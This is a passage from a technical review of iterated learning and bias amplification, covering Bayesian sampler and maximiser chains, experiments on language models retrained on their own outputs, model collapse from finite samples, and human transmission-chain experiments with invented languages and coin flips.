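Watching individual learners doesn't settle whether they sample, either. In *An experiment in iterated function learning*, Ferdinand and Zuidema repeated the experiment with blue and red bars online. Five of the eight chains that began with random pairings reached a rising line. Some participants hedged between two rules, which looks like sampling, but they might have been choosing only between their favourite rules.

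### Ren and colleagues' theory for language models

Neural networks may behave like maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual method of training them, can amount to a search for the most probable hypothesis. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews a 2021 simulation in which Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik ran 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks learned quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". Monotone quantifiers were slightly easier for them to learn. "More than three" is monotone because if "more than three cats are asleep" is true, it stays true when another cat falls asleep. Chains that began with random quantifiers could end up with monotone ones. A chain of samplers with a strong bias would produce a similar result, so the simulation shows that networks' biases affect the outcome, but not that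 the chain exaggerates them.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to large language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They divided each generation into three phases. In the imitation phase, a fresh agent updates its prior on examples from its predecessor. In the interaction phase, a task or a judge rules out some hypotheses. In the transmission phase, the agent picks the most probable remaining hypothesis and writes examples for its successor.

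Their Proposition 1 concerns the long run. If H_eff is the set of hypotheses that the interaction phase allows and P₀ is the shared prior, then every agent after enough generations is certain of a single hypothesis:

P(h) → 1 for h = h\*, where h\* is a maximum of P₀(h) within H_eff

The formal statement allows a local maximum, and its proof follows the EM argument, treating a perfect filter as a new prior that is zero outside H_eff. Ren and colleagues see the exaggeration as useful when the bias is good, because a model that only slightly prefers correct answers will come to give them reliably. It is harmful when the bias is bad, and it also reduces variety, because a good hypothesis disappears even if its prior is only slightly below the best one's. They suggest stopping early or adding examples of the hypotheses that are dying out.

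A simulation tested the proposition with Bayesian agents that named four objects. The prior favoured languages with short descriptions, so the most probable kind used one name for everything. That kind became dominant when there was no interaction phase. When the agents also had an interaction phase, in which they had to identify objects from each other's names, a systematic language became dominant instead, whichever kind the chain started with.

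The proposition is too strong if taken literally. The two-language chain meets its assumptions about priors and choice, but with one utterance per generation it never settles on either language. The proof relies on each learner receiving enough data to represent everything the previous speaker might produce. With that much data, a learner can usually identify the speaker's language, so the prior has little chance to change it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that very large samples slow the chain. When the hypotheses are clearly distinct, such samples can stop it. For example, if each learner in the two-language chain heard a perfectly representative sample, a chain that started with L2 would stay there. The proposition works better as a description of a tendency, which is how Ren and colleagues use it in their experiments.

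Proposition 2 connects the theory to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt and its weights stay the same. A Bayesian model would produce new examples by averaging over hypotheses:

P(d_new | d_old) = Σ_h P(d_new | h) × P(h | d_old)

Ren and colleagues adapt an argument by Xie and colleagues (2022). As the number of examples grows, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that produced them, and the contributions of all other hypotheses vanish. The model then behaves as if it had picked the most probable hypothesis and generated its output from it.

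### Rule induction

The first experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, all now several releases old. In the task, which came from the ACRE dataset, the model has to work out which objects switch on a light. It sees three examples, such as "B alone: off" and "A, B and C together: on", writes a rule that marks each object as on, off or undetermined, and produces new examples from that rule. The next generation in the chain sees only the new examples.

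With five objects there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. Ren and colleagues read the probability of each rule off the model's output and calculated the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is 0 when one rule is certain and 5.49 when all 243 are equally likely, though Ren and colleagues give the second figure as roughly 5.34. Over the generations the entropy fell almost to 0, and it fell faster at lower temperatures, which make a model favour its most probable words more strongly.

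This is consistent with Proposition 1, but it would also be consistent with a chain of samplers. Entropy measures how sure one learner is, while the sampler theorem concerns how often each hypothesis appears across many learners. In the two-language example with ten utterances, almost every sampler is nearly certain of its language, yet 40% speak L2.

In a second, more informative test, Ren and colleagues renamed the last object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. The sentence had nothing to do with the light, but it made the model more likely to mark the object as off. They varied the sentence's wording and position to create six strengths of bias. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the probability of "screen: off" rose to nearly 1 for five of the six. Samplers would have ended up at different probabilities for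 different strengths, so this is the paper's best evidence for exaggeration. However, the model always needed at least one example before it would give a rule, so they could not measure the prior directly and the evidence is not conclusive.

They then added an interaction phase. Each chain began with eight examples that fitted two rules. The rules differed only in the status of the screen, and the target was the rule with the screen off. In self-refine, the model checked its own rule against the eight examples and revised it. In hypothesis search, a separate program checked the rule.

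| Model | Procedure | Original examples explained, of 8 | Chains ending with the screen off | Chains ending with the target rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | Imitation only | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| | Self-refine | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| | Hypothesis search | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | Imitation only | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| | Self-refine | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| | Hypothesis search | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
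| Claude 3 Haiku | Imitation only | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
| | Self-refine | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
| | Hypothesis search | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Imitation only | 5.5 | 20% | 10% |
| | Hypothesis search | 6.5 | 30% | 30% |

Without checking, the chains drifted away from their starting examples. Checking with a program helped all four models. Self-refine had mixed effects. It halved Claude 3 Haiku's success rate, but it made "screen: off" less common in two of the three models that could self-refine. Mixtral hardly picked up the planted bias, since its rate was close to the 33% expected from choosing among the three statuses at random.

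### Acronyms

The next experiment involved no written rule. Ren and colleagues gave the model 20 acronyms with their expansions, such as "IL: infinite loop", and it produced 20 more, which became the examples for the next generation. They counted how many acronyms were also among the 60,000 most frequent English words in a large corpus. They expected this share to rise because language models are biased toward frequent words.

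They also ran versions with a filter, which chose the examples for the next generation from everything the chain had produced so far.

| Common words among the first 20 acronyms | Final share, no filter | Final share, passing on only uncommon words | Final share, passing on only common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (10%) | 44% | 22% | 76% |
| 4 (20%) | 94% | 25% | 100% |
| 6 (30%) | 93% | 45% | 99% |
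| 8 (40%) | 98% | 34% | 100% |
| 10 (50%) | 96% | 50% | 99% |

The drift towards common words is large and appears from every starting point. Passing on only uncommon words limited this drift, but the share of common words ended below its starting level in only one of the five cases. A filter could also influence the length of the common words. Favouring long ones gave acronyms averaging 5 to 8 letters, while favouring short ones gave an average of about 4.

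These results still don't show whether chains exaggerate the prior or only converge to it. If a model that saw no examples would produce 95% common words, a chain of samplers would end up at 95% too. One would have to measure the share the model produces without examples first, then check whether the chain exceeds it.

### Which step produces the peak

Proposition 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Language models average over possible continuations, and Griffiths and Kalish proved that when ideal learners average, the chain converges to the prior predictive distribution, which does not exaggerate the prior. Ren and colleagues avoid this result by letting the number of examples grow until averaging and maximising give nearly the same result.

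Two learners can behave almost identically in each generation and end up in different places. With ten utterances per generation in the two-language example, samplers and maximisers each switch languages less than once in 600 generations. Yet the long-run share of L1 is 60% for samplers and 92% for maximisers, because it depends on the ratio between the rates of switching in each direction, both of which are very low. An approximation that is good for one generation is therefore a poor guide to the end of the chain.

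So something else must produce the peak, possibly the experimental procedure. In the rule-induction task, the model commits to a single written rule. Ren and colleagues describe this step as selecting the most probable rule, which makes the learner a maximiser by design.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its own probabilities. At lower temperatures, it raises each probability to a higher power and rescales, so at 0.1, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 98% and 2%. If learners in the two-language example hear two utterances and choose a language at a temperature of 0.5, L1 settles at 67%, between the samplers' 60% and the maximisers' 95%.

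A model can also be nearly deterministic at a temperature of 1, because it already gives almost all the probability to one answer. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) examined a coin-flip chain from *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024). In this chain, a model sees the result of ten flips and estimates the number of heads in a hundred. A computer then simulates ten flips of a coin with the estimated bias, and the model estimates again. Zhu and Griffiths treated such chains as a way to sample from the model's prior. In this one, the estimates clustered at 0 and 100 heads.

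Cui and Yu show that a chain can end at an extreme even if the learner has no prior. Suppose the learner sees 10 coin flips and scales up the result, so that 7 heads out of 10 becomes an estimate of 70 out of 100. A computer then uses that estimate to generate the next 10 flips. Eventually all ten flips come up heads or all ten come up tails, and the estimate never changes again. A chain that starts with 7 heads has a 70% chance of ending with all heads. Cui and Yu call this result a "false prior", which can be distinguished from a true prior because it depends on where the chain started.

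Six models were tested from different starting points at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o mini failed because its end points closely followed the starting proportion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended up with the same spread of estimates from any start, and for the two Claude models it centred on a fair coin. All six models passed when the task was to estimate how long a person would live. Whether a language model acts as a sampler therefore depends on the model and the task. A chain that ends at an extreme is weak evidence about the prior until someone has varied its starting point.

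### Longer answers

In their last experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a model's weights with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one. In each round, Llama 2 7B wrote several responses to a prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained Llama on the best and the worst. The updated model then wrote the next round's responses.

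The answers kept getting longer, until they were much longer than those of the model before preference training and those of a model trained on human feedback without such a loop. Ren and colleagues see this as the loop amplifying a bias in the prior. When they told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high, but helpfulness dropped when they asked for very short answers.

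But this experiment changed only the annotator, the model that did the ranking. It shows that the annotator's preferences affect length, but not whether Llama's prior does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that human annotators and reward models prefer longer responses even when quality is equal. The source of the preferences also affected length in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), where a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on a simple rule that preferred the response from the larger of two models.

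The rising win rate is also hard to interpret because GPT-4 was the judge. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that DPO improved three sizes of another model by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points on a standard benchmark and by 3.2 to 7.0 points on a version that controls for length.

DPO itself may also contribute. It scores a response by summing a quantity over all its words, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the argument that this sum grows with length regardless of what the annotator wants. In 11 of 12 settings, length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the trained models' implicit scores, even with an explicit length penalty.

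The explanations become hard to separate when a model judges its own answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the scores implicit in a DPO-trained model to rank that model's new responses. The higher-ranked responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the lower-ranked ones, and correcting for length changed the difference to −21. The model had probably learned to prefer longer responses from annotators in its first round of training, but by the next round that preference was part of the model. Proposition 1 assumes the prior stays the same in every generation, but here each round of training changes it.

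The best evidence on this point comes from a later study, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), which used no annotator. It always treated the latest model's response as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Planted traits reliably grew stronger when the weights carried over between rounds, but mostly did not when every round started again from the original model. A fixed prior cannot explain that difference, because Proposition 1 applies to chains in which every learner starts out the same, and those chains mostly failed to amplify the traits.

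Under the classical convergence theorem, a chain of samplers that starts out more extreme than its prior moves back towards it. Only maximisers, or something that acts like them, would make the chain more extreme. Guo and colleagues nevertheless credit Ren and colleagues with showing that self-training steadily amplifies prior biases, and attribute this to the theorem. In their own fine-tuning experiments, Guo and colleagues found that some features of the language rose and then fell, which steady amplification would not produce.

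## The view that drift comes from lost information

On this view, finite samples are enough to make a chain drift, even if its learners have no biases. Suppose a model writes 10,000 sentences for its successor and uses a certain phrase in one sentence out of 10,000 on average. The phrase then has a 37% chance of not appearing in the batch. If it doesn't appear and the successor copies the frequencies it finds, neither the successor nor any later model will use the phrase. Common phrases are less likely to disappear, but their frequencies also vary by chance from batch to batch, and nothing returns them to their original values.

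Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the argument to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They list three sources of error: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training procedures. They consider finite samples the main source. They show that even if a learner copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, a single item eventually makes up all the output. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its frequency in the original data.

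They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on model-generated continuations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. The damage was minor when each generation also trained on 10% of the original data. But the models generated their continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text and so favours common phrasing however large the sample is. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of sampling.

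### Two words for one object

The simplest case has two words for the same thing, such as "sofa" and "couch". Each learner hears N examples, x of which are "sofa", estimates the frequency of "sofa" as x/N, and produces N new examples at that frequency. x/N is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable.

Variety can be measured as the chance that two examples, picked at random from the same generation, use different words. If the same example can come up twice, this happens with probability 1/N, and then the words cannot differ. Otherwise the two examples are independent productions of one learner, and they differ as often as two picks from the data that learner heard. The expected variety V therefore shrinks by a fixed factor:

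V_next = (1 − 1/N) × V

With ten examples per generation, half the variety is lost after about 7 generations. This takes about 693 generations with 1,000 examples and about 34,700 with 50,000, the number of passages in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because N counts only the times the choice comes up. If only ten of the 50,000 passages mention a sofa, N is 10 for this pair of words. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) make the same point about human languages, where chance affects rare words more because learners hear fewer examples of them.

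While variety shrinks, the expected frequency of each word stays the same. A learner who hears "sofa" in six examples out of ten will say it 60% of the time on average. The frequency is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chain still eventually loses either "sofa" or "couch" for good, just as Cui and Yu's coin-flip chain without a prior ends with all heads or all tails. Because the average cannot change, 60% of chains that start at 60% "sofa" end up with only "sofa", and the other 40% end up with only "couch".

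With many items instead of two, the rarest are usually the first to disappear. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, give an approximate formula for the chance that an item with starting frequency p has disappeared by generation t:

P(gone by t) = e^(−2Np/t)

For instance, an item that appears in ten of 100,000 examples has an even chance of disappearing within 29 generations. For an item that appears in 1,000 of them, it takes about 2,900 generations to reach the same chance.

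Benati and colleagues tested the formula on a small neural network that learned to predict sequences with 30 possible states. They retrained it on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per round, until one state vanished, and repeated this 100 times. The first state vanished after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of times closely matched the formula, which has no adjustable settings. In this case, the network's biases hardly affected the timing. Benati and colleagues leave larger architectures and language models to future work.

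### Absorption in a wider class of models

The argument extends beyond word frequencies. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; a version appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) studies exponential families, a large group of standard statistical models that includes coin flips and the bell curve. A few averages determine each of these models completely, and a maximum likelihood fit exactly reproduces the averages in its training sample, so each average is a martingale. If an average has an upper and a lower limit, it wanders until it reaches an absorbing state, which the chain cannot leave.

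One of their examples, from physics, amounts to rows of 20 switches, each on or off. If the model's only parameter is how often switches are on, the chain ends with every switch on or every switch off, and the odds depend on the share that were on at the start. If a second parameter describes how strongly the switches influence one another, the chain may instead end with the same number of switches on in every row, such as 12. In simulations, that number tended to be close to the starting average, so someone who monitored only the average could miss this kind of collapse.

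Jangjoo and colleagues describe the outcome as an amplification of biases in the initial data. This is true of most runs, but in some the minority takes over.

They then change the set-up in two ways. The learner may be a maximiser with a prior, instead of fitting the data alone. Or each generation may include m examples from a fixed outside source. For large samples, the long-run distribution of the parameters θ is:

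P(θ) = c × p₀(θ)^(2u) × e^(−2m D(θ))

Here p₀ is the prior, u is 1 if the learner uses the prior and 0 if not, D(θ) measures how far the model is from the outside source, and c makes the probabilities add up to one. If no such c exists, the chain has no stable long-run distribution and collapses. With neither a prior nor outside data, the formula gives every θ equal weight over an infinite range, so no such c exists.

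A single outside example per generation can be enough to prevent this, however many examples the model itself supplies. This is surprising, because one example among a million normally makes no difference to an estimate. But in a loop, a larger sample reduces both the outside example's weight and the random variation it has to counteract, in the same proportion.

A chain can avoid collapse and still drift widely. If the outside source uses "sofa" and "couch" equally often and adds one example per generation, then according to the formula, the frequency of "sofa" in the chain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Neither word disappears permanently, but their frequencies still drift over the whole range. Gilestro (2026) calculates in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that one outside example per generation preserves two thirds of the source's variety and ten preserve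 95%.

The prior must also be the right kind. Jangjoo and colleagues describe a Poisson model, which models how many events occur in a given period, with a prior that favours low rates. A chain of these models collapses to a rate of zero despite the prior. Once a sample contains no events, the most probable rate is zero, and a model with that rate produces no events. Outside data prevent this if they sometimes contain an event.

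When the prior affects the outcome, the formula contains its square, so parameters that the prior makes twice as probable as others end up four times as probable. This is an exact case of maximisers exaggerating their prior. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that neural networks have far more parameters than the classical statistics behind these results assumes.

### The prior as mutation

In *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) the two-word learner has a prior whose strength and shape depend on a single number, α. The prior, called a Beta distribution, has roughly the effect of α/2 imaginary examples of each word, heard before the real ones. If α/2 is 1, the learner considers all frequencies equally likely. If it is larger, the learner expects both words to be in use, and if it is smaller, the learner expects one word to dominate. After hearing "sofa" in x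 of N examples, the average of the learner's posterior is:

(x + α/2) / (N + α)

A chain of samplers settles at the prior, as before, but Reali and Griffiths also consider learners who use the average itself. It can be rewritten as a mixture:

[N / (N + α)] × x/N + [α / (N + α)] × 1/2

Each new example thus copies a randomly chosen example from the previous generation with probability N/(N + α), and otherwise picks one of the two words by a coin toss. Geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model and use it to study genetic drift, the chance changes in how common a gene variant is when a finite population reproduces. Examples correspond to copies of a gene, and the prior corresponds to mutation, which can bring back a variant that has disappeared. Reali and Griffiths develop the comparison further in *Words as alleles*.

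The equivalence connects the two accounts. If α is zero, there is no mutation and the chain permanently loses one of the words. With any α above zero, the chain has a stationary distribution that does not depend on the starting frequencies.

For learners who use the average, that distribution is approximately a Beta distribution with α/(1 + α/N) in place of the prior's α/2, so for large N the number of imaginary examples nearly doubles. This agrees with Jangjoo and colleagues' squared prior if the parameter is the log odds, as it is in their framework.

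The doubling can reverse the outcome. With α = 1.5 and ten examples per generation, each learner expects one word to dominate, yet the chain spends most of its time with both words in regular use. A language model with fixed weights generates every passage from the same probabilities, so it resembles these learners more than samplers. Griffiths and Kalish found that averaging learners keep to the prior, but their result assumes that learners average over whole batches of data rather than settling on one average frequency and generating every example from it.

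### Words and coin flips in the laboratory

Reali and Griffiths tested people on the same problem. In their first experiment, 30 students learned names for six moving objects. Each object appeared ten times, each time with one of two invented words, and the less common word appeared zero to five times. The students then saw each object ten more times and chose a word for it each time.

| Times the less common word appeared in training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
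|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of times students chose it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The students seem to have matched the frequencies they heard and showed little sign of preferring regular naming. Only six of the 30 used a single word for each object throughout.

The second experiment arranged 50 new students into ten chains of five, and each student's choices became the next student's training data. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had only one name. Reali and Griffiths conclude that people have a bias towards regularity that is too weak to notice in one generation but becomes visible over a chain.

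The fitted model supports this less clearly than it seems to. The sampler model fitted best with α/2 = 0.026, equivalent to about a twentieth of one imaginary example in total. This prior technically favours regularity, but it is very close to no prior at all. Learners with an α this small barely change the expected frequency of either word, and over five generations their chains lose variety mainly through chance.

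The speed of the change is better evidence. If students had copied frequencies exactly, about two thirds of the initial variety should have remained after four generations. The fitted sampler model loses variety faster because sampling a frequency adds more noise, but it still leaves a little under half. With the actual students, no variety remained. One explanation is that students differ, and a single student who always regularises removes the variation in all six objects at once. Later students could still choose the lost words, but the first experiment suggests that they rarely would.

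A third experiment used the same design with coin flips. Fifty participants, again in ten chains of five, watched ten flips and predicted ten more. The first person in each chain saw a nine-to-one split, which the experimenter produced by secretly switching to a two-headed or two-tailed coin. In nine of the ten chains the predictions moved towards an even split. The best-fitting α/2 was 4.38, which means each person closed almost half of the remaining distance to 50%.

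Lost information cannot explain this result, because random copying reduces variety on average and here variety increased. The number of examples was the same as in the word experiment, so the difference must come from what people expected of words and of coins. In the tenth chain, the first person predicted ten tails after seeing nine, and the later predictions stayed extreme. Reali and Griffiths could account for that chain by adding to the prior a small probability that the coin is biased.

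### Separate runs and the direction of change

The two accounts make different predictions about many chains that start from the same data. The table shows chains that begin with "sofa" in nine of ten examples. In one set of chains, the learners copy frequencies. In the other, they are samplers who consider all frequencies equally likely before seeing any data.

| Generation | Average share of "sofa", no prior | Variety, no prior | Average share of "sofa", uniform prior | Variety, uniform prior |
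|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 0.18 | 90% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.16 | 83% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.11 | 66% | 0.29 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.02 | 51% | 0.30 |
| Long run | 90% | 0 | 50% | 0.30 |

Without a prior, separate runs end in different places. The starting data determine the odds of each outcome, but nobody can predict how a particular run will end. With a prior, the starting data eventually stop mattering, and anyone who knows the prior can predict which direction the average will move.

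Runs with a prior can still differ from one another. If the prior favours one word dominating but has no preference between the two, some runs will settle on "sofa" for long periods and others on "couch", much as they would through drift. The two cases differ in how they depend on the starting data. If the data start at 90% "sofa", drift produces nine "sofa" chains for every "couch" chain, while the prior eventually produces equal numbers from any start. Cui and Yu's test for false priors relies on the same difference.

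Rare items are especially easy to misread. Without any prior, an item that starts at 1% disappears in 99% of runs, which can look like a systematic bias against it. Its average frequency across runs stays at 1% only because it takes over completely in the remaining runs, and an experiment with 20 runs has an 82% chance of containing none of those. Items of middling frequency are more informative. If two words start equally common and the same one takes over in all 20 runs, drift is a very poor explanation, because it would produce that result in about two of every million experiments.

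Blythe (2011) recommends random copying as a null model for language change, the explanation to rule out before proposing a more specific one. The same approach suits self-training, and Gilestro applies it to several kinds of neural network by measuring how far each departs from pure drift. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than under pure drift. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Trained on handwritten digits and then only on its own images, it went from 30 kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro reproduces the slower loss by adding mutation towards a prior, and the faster loss by lowering the temperature.

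Temperature produces change that fits neither account. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that gives "sofa" 60% and "couch" 40% writes "sofa" 69% of the time, and a successor that copies this will write it even more often. The direction is predictable, since whichever word is ahead tends to gain, but the outcome still depends on the starting data. A temperature above 1 pushes the words towards equal use, whatever the start. In line with this, *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier work in which loops without fresh data end up either giving almost all the probability to a single output or making all outputs almost equally likely.

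Outside data can make separate runs agree even when the learners have no prior. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a loop that keeps all its past data and repeatedly estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve. They prove that if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small, the estimates converge to the true values. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence of a shared prior only if no outside data entered the loop.

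## The view that use and outside data decide the outcome

On the fourth view, the outcome depends on the learner's prior, on which output is good enough to use, and on what enters the chain from outside. The earlier accounts explain drift by what learners expect or by how much data they receive, but people also use a language between learning it and passing it on. According to *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, forms spread when they are easy to learn, easy to produce or useful for communication, and a learner's prior mainly concerns ease of learning.

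### A language for 27 pictures

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, asked people to learn an "alien" language of labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. In the first language, every picture had its own random string of two to four syllables. A participant studied 14 of the labelled pictures and then typed a label for all 27. The next participant studied 14 pictures with the labels the previous participant had typed, and so on for ten people. Nobody guessed that the labels came from another participant, and many people did not notice that the test included pictures they had never studied.

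The languages in all four chains became much easier to learn. Kirby and colleagues scored the difference between each person's labels and the previous person's from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and this score fell by 0.75 on average. Late in some chains, participants reproduced all 27 labels perfectly, including the 13 they had not seen.

They could do so because the languages had lost most of their words. One language ended up with "tuge" for everything that moved horizontally, "poi" for everything that spiralled, and different words for bouncing objects depending on their shape. All four languages stopped distinguishing colours. One participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens".

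In the second experiment, the experimenters made one change that the participants could not see. If a label applied to several pictures, they kept one of those pictures, chosen at random, in the next person's training set and withheld the others. A participant could still use one label for many pictures, but the next participant would see it with only one of them.

| Distinct words in the four chains | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
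|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27 in each | 17, 17, 24, 23 | 4, 6, 5, 11 | 2, 4, 5, 4 |
| Filter against ambiguous labels | 27 in each | 23, 26, 11, 19 | 21, 16, 17, 17 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |

The filtered languages also became easier to learn, though less so, with the error falling by 0.43. In one of them, almost every word came to have three parts, one each for colour, shape and movement, so someone who knew the parts could label a picture they had never seen without losing any distinctions.

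Kirby and colleagues use the comparison to argue that participants were not just reproducing the habits of their native language. Both groups were students at the same university doing the same task, so their native languages cannot explain why one group's languages lost words while the other's acquired word parts. The same argument applies to the prior in general, since there is no reason to think the two groups had different expectations.

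Each experiment had only four chains, so the details are less certain than the contrast. The filter also worked only partly. Three of the four filtered languages were still quite ambiguous, ending with 12 to 16 words for 27 pictures.

### Learning and communication

The filter was an artificial substitute for the demands of conversation. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), by Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith, replaced it with actual communication. According to Kirby's 2017 review, two participants learned the same language for twelve scenes, which combined three shapes with four textures. They then played a game in which one sent a label and the other had to pick the right scene from several. They alternated roles. The labels that one of them used last became the training material for the next pair.

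These chains produced compositional languages, in which one part of a word described the shape and another the texture. In a comparison condition, each pair of people stayed together for the whole experiment, with no new learners. Their languages hardly changed. Every scene kept its own arbitrary word, which works well for two people who already know the words.

Learning alone produced languages with very few words, communication alone left an arbitrary list, and the two together produced structure. A drawing experiment by Tamariz and Kirby, which Kirby also reviews, supports the learning part of this explanation. Drawings became simpler along the chain when participants had to redraw a picture from memory, but remained as complex as the original when the picture stayed in view.

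All the participants already spoke a compositional language, so the 2015 study repeated the experiment with Bayesian agents whose prior was known. The agents had four meanings and four possible strings, which makes 256 possible languages. The prior favoured languages with short descriptions, and the simplest are the four that use one string for every meaning. Another 24 give each meaning its own string, and of these, 8 are compositional and 16 are arbitrary lists. When the agents communicated, they avoided ambiguous strings.

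The simulation produced the same three outcomes as the experiments. Learning alone led to a single word for everything, communication alone led to an arbitrary list, and the two together led to a compositional language. This is the clearest evidence for the fourth view, because the prior was the same in all three cases and only the use of the language changed.

### Several teachers

The convergence theorem can also fail without any filter or communication. Kirby reviewed Bayesian models of iterated learning and concluded that in most of them the prior influences the final distribution of languages but does not match it exactly. In some of these models the learners are still samplers, and only whom or what they learn from is different.

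In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) drops the assumption that each learner has one teacher. In his model, a very large population speaks a mixture of two languages. Each learner hears a few utterances, each from a different, randomly chosen speaker, and then samples one language from the posterior. Speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. The table shows the final share of L1, the language the prior favours, when both languages start out equally common.

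| Prior for L1 | 1 utterance | 2 utterances | 3 utterances | 5 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 55% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

With three or more utterances, nearly everyone ends up speaking L1, and the strength of the prior makes almost no difference. The same was true of maximisers, but for them the exaggeration was strongest when they had little data, whereas here it grows with the amount of data.

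The starting mixture also affects the outcome. With a prior of 0.6 and three utterances, L1 becomes dominant only if at least about 45% of the population speaks it at the start. Below that threshold, L2 takes over and L1's share drops to about 3%, even though every learner would lean towards L1 without evidence.

This happens because the learners assume that everything they hear comes from a single language. Suppose two of the three utterances fit L1 and one fits L2. If the language is L1, one speaker made a mistake, and if it is L2, two did. One mistake is 19 times as probable as two, so a learner with a prior of 0.6 for L1 picks it 97% of the time, although only two thirds of the utterances support it. The more common language therefore tends to spread.

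In a larger version with 27 languages, Smith found that the outcome did not even preserve the prior's ranking of the languages. Some with a high or middling prior ended up rarer than some with the lowest.

Smith notes that more sophisticated learners, who allow that their teachers may speak different languages, might restore convergence to the prior. A language model can likewise learn that some writers use one form and others another, so it does not have to settle on one variety. Smith's result shows how fragile the theorem is, but it does not imply that a model trained on many writers will adopt the majority's habits.

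### What the world adds

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem assumes that learners don't treat the things people talk about as evidence about the language. Perfors and Navarro (2011) drop this assumption in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*. For example, someone who has seen many animals that fall into two obvious groups might reasonably expect the language to have a word for each group, before hearing either word.

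If x stands for the scenes a learner sees and Q(x) for how often the world produces them, the chain settles approximately at:

P(h) in the long run ≈ Σ_x P(h | x) × Q(x)

Each language ends up roughly as common as learners would expect after seeing typical scenes but hearing no words. This approximation holds only if every learner sees a representative sample of scenes.

Suppose the prior gives 70% to a language that sorts objects by size and 30% to one that sorts them by colour. In a world where the objects fall into clear colour groups, a typical batch of scenes might favour the colour language by four to one. The colour language would then settle at 63% instead of 30%. If learners saw twice as many scenes, the evidence would favour it by sixteen to one and it would settle at 87%. More data therefore changes where the chain settles as well as slowing it, whereas under the original theorem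 it only slows the chain.

Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares that differed in size and in shade from black to white. In one version, both properties varied in even steps. In another, the sizes formed a small group and a large group with a gap between them, and in a third, the shades formed a dark group and a light group. Each version had two chains of 20 people. Each chain started with 36 random words as labels for the squares, and nobody filtered the labels.

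The table shows how closely the final languages matched a two-word language based on size or on shade. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

| Version | Match with sorting by size | Match with sorting by shade |
|---|---|---|
| Even steps | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gap between sizes | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Gap between shades | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The effect is large, but Perfors and Navarro acknowledge that two chains per version are few. Someone who thinks the prior decides the outcome could also argue that people have different expectations about different sets of squares, and that each chain converged on the expectations for its own set. Perfors and Navarro reply that this explanation works only if all learners see the same items. But everyone in a given version of their experiment labelled the same 36 squares, so the results fit either explanation. Under both, one cannot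 predict the language from the learners alone.

In self-training, the prompts are the nearest equivalent of the scenes. Developers who choose the prompts may influence how the model drifts even if they never correct an answer.

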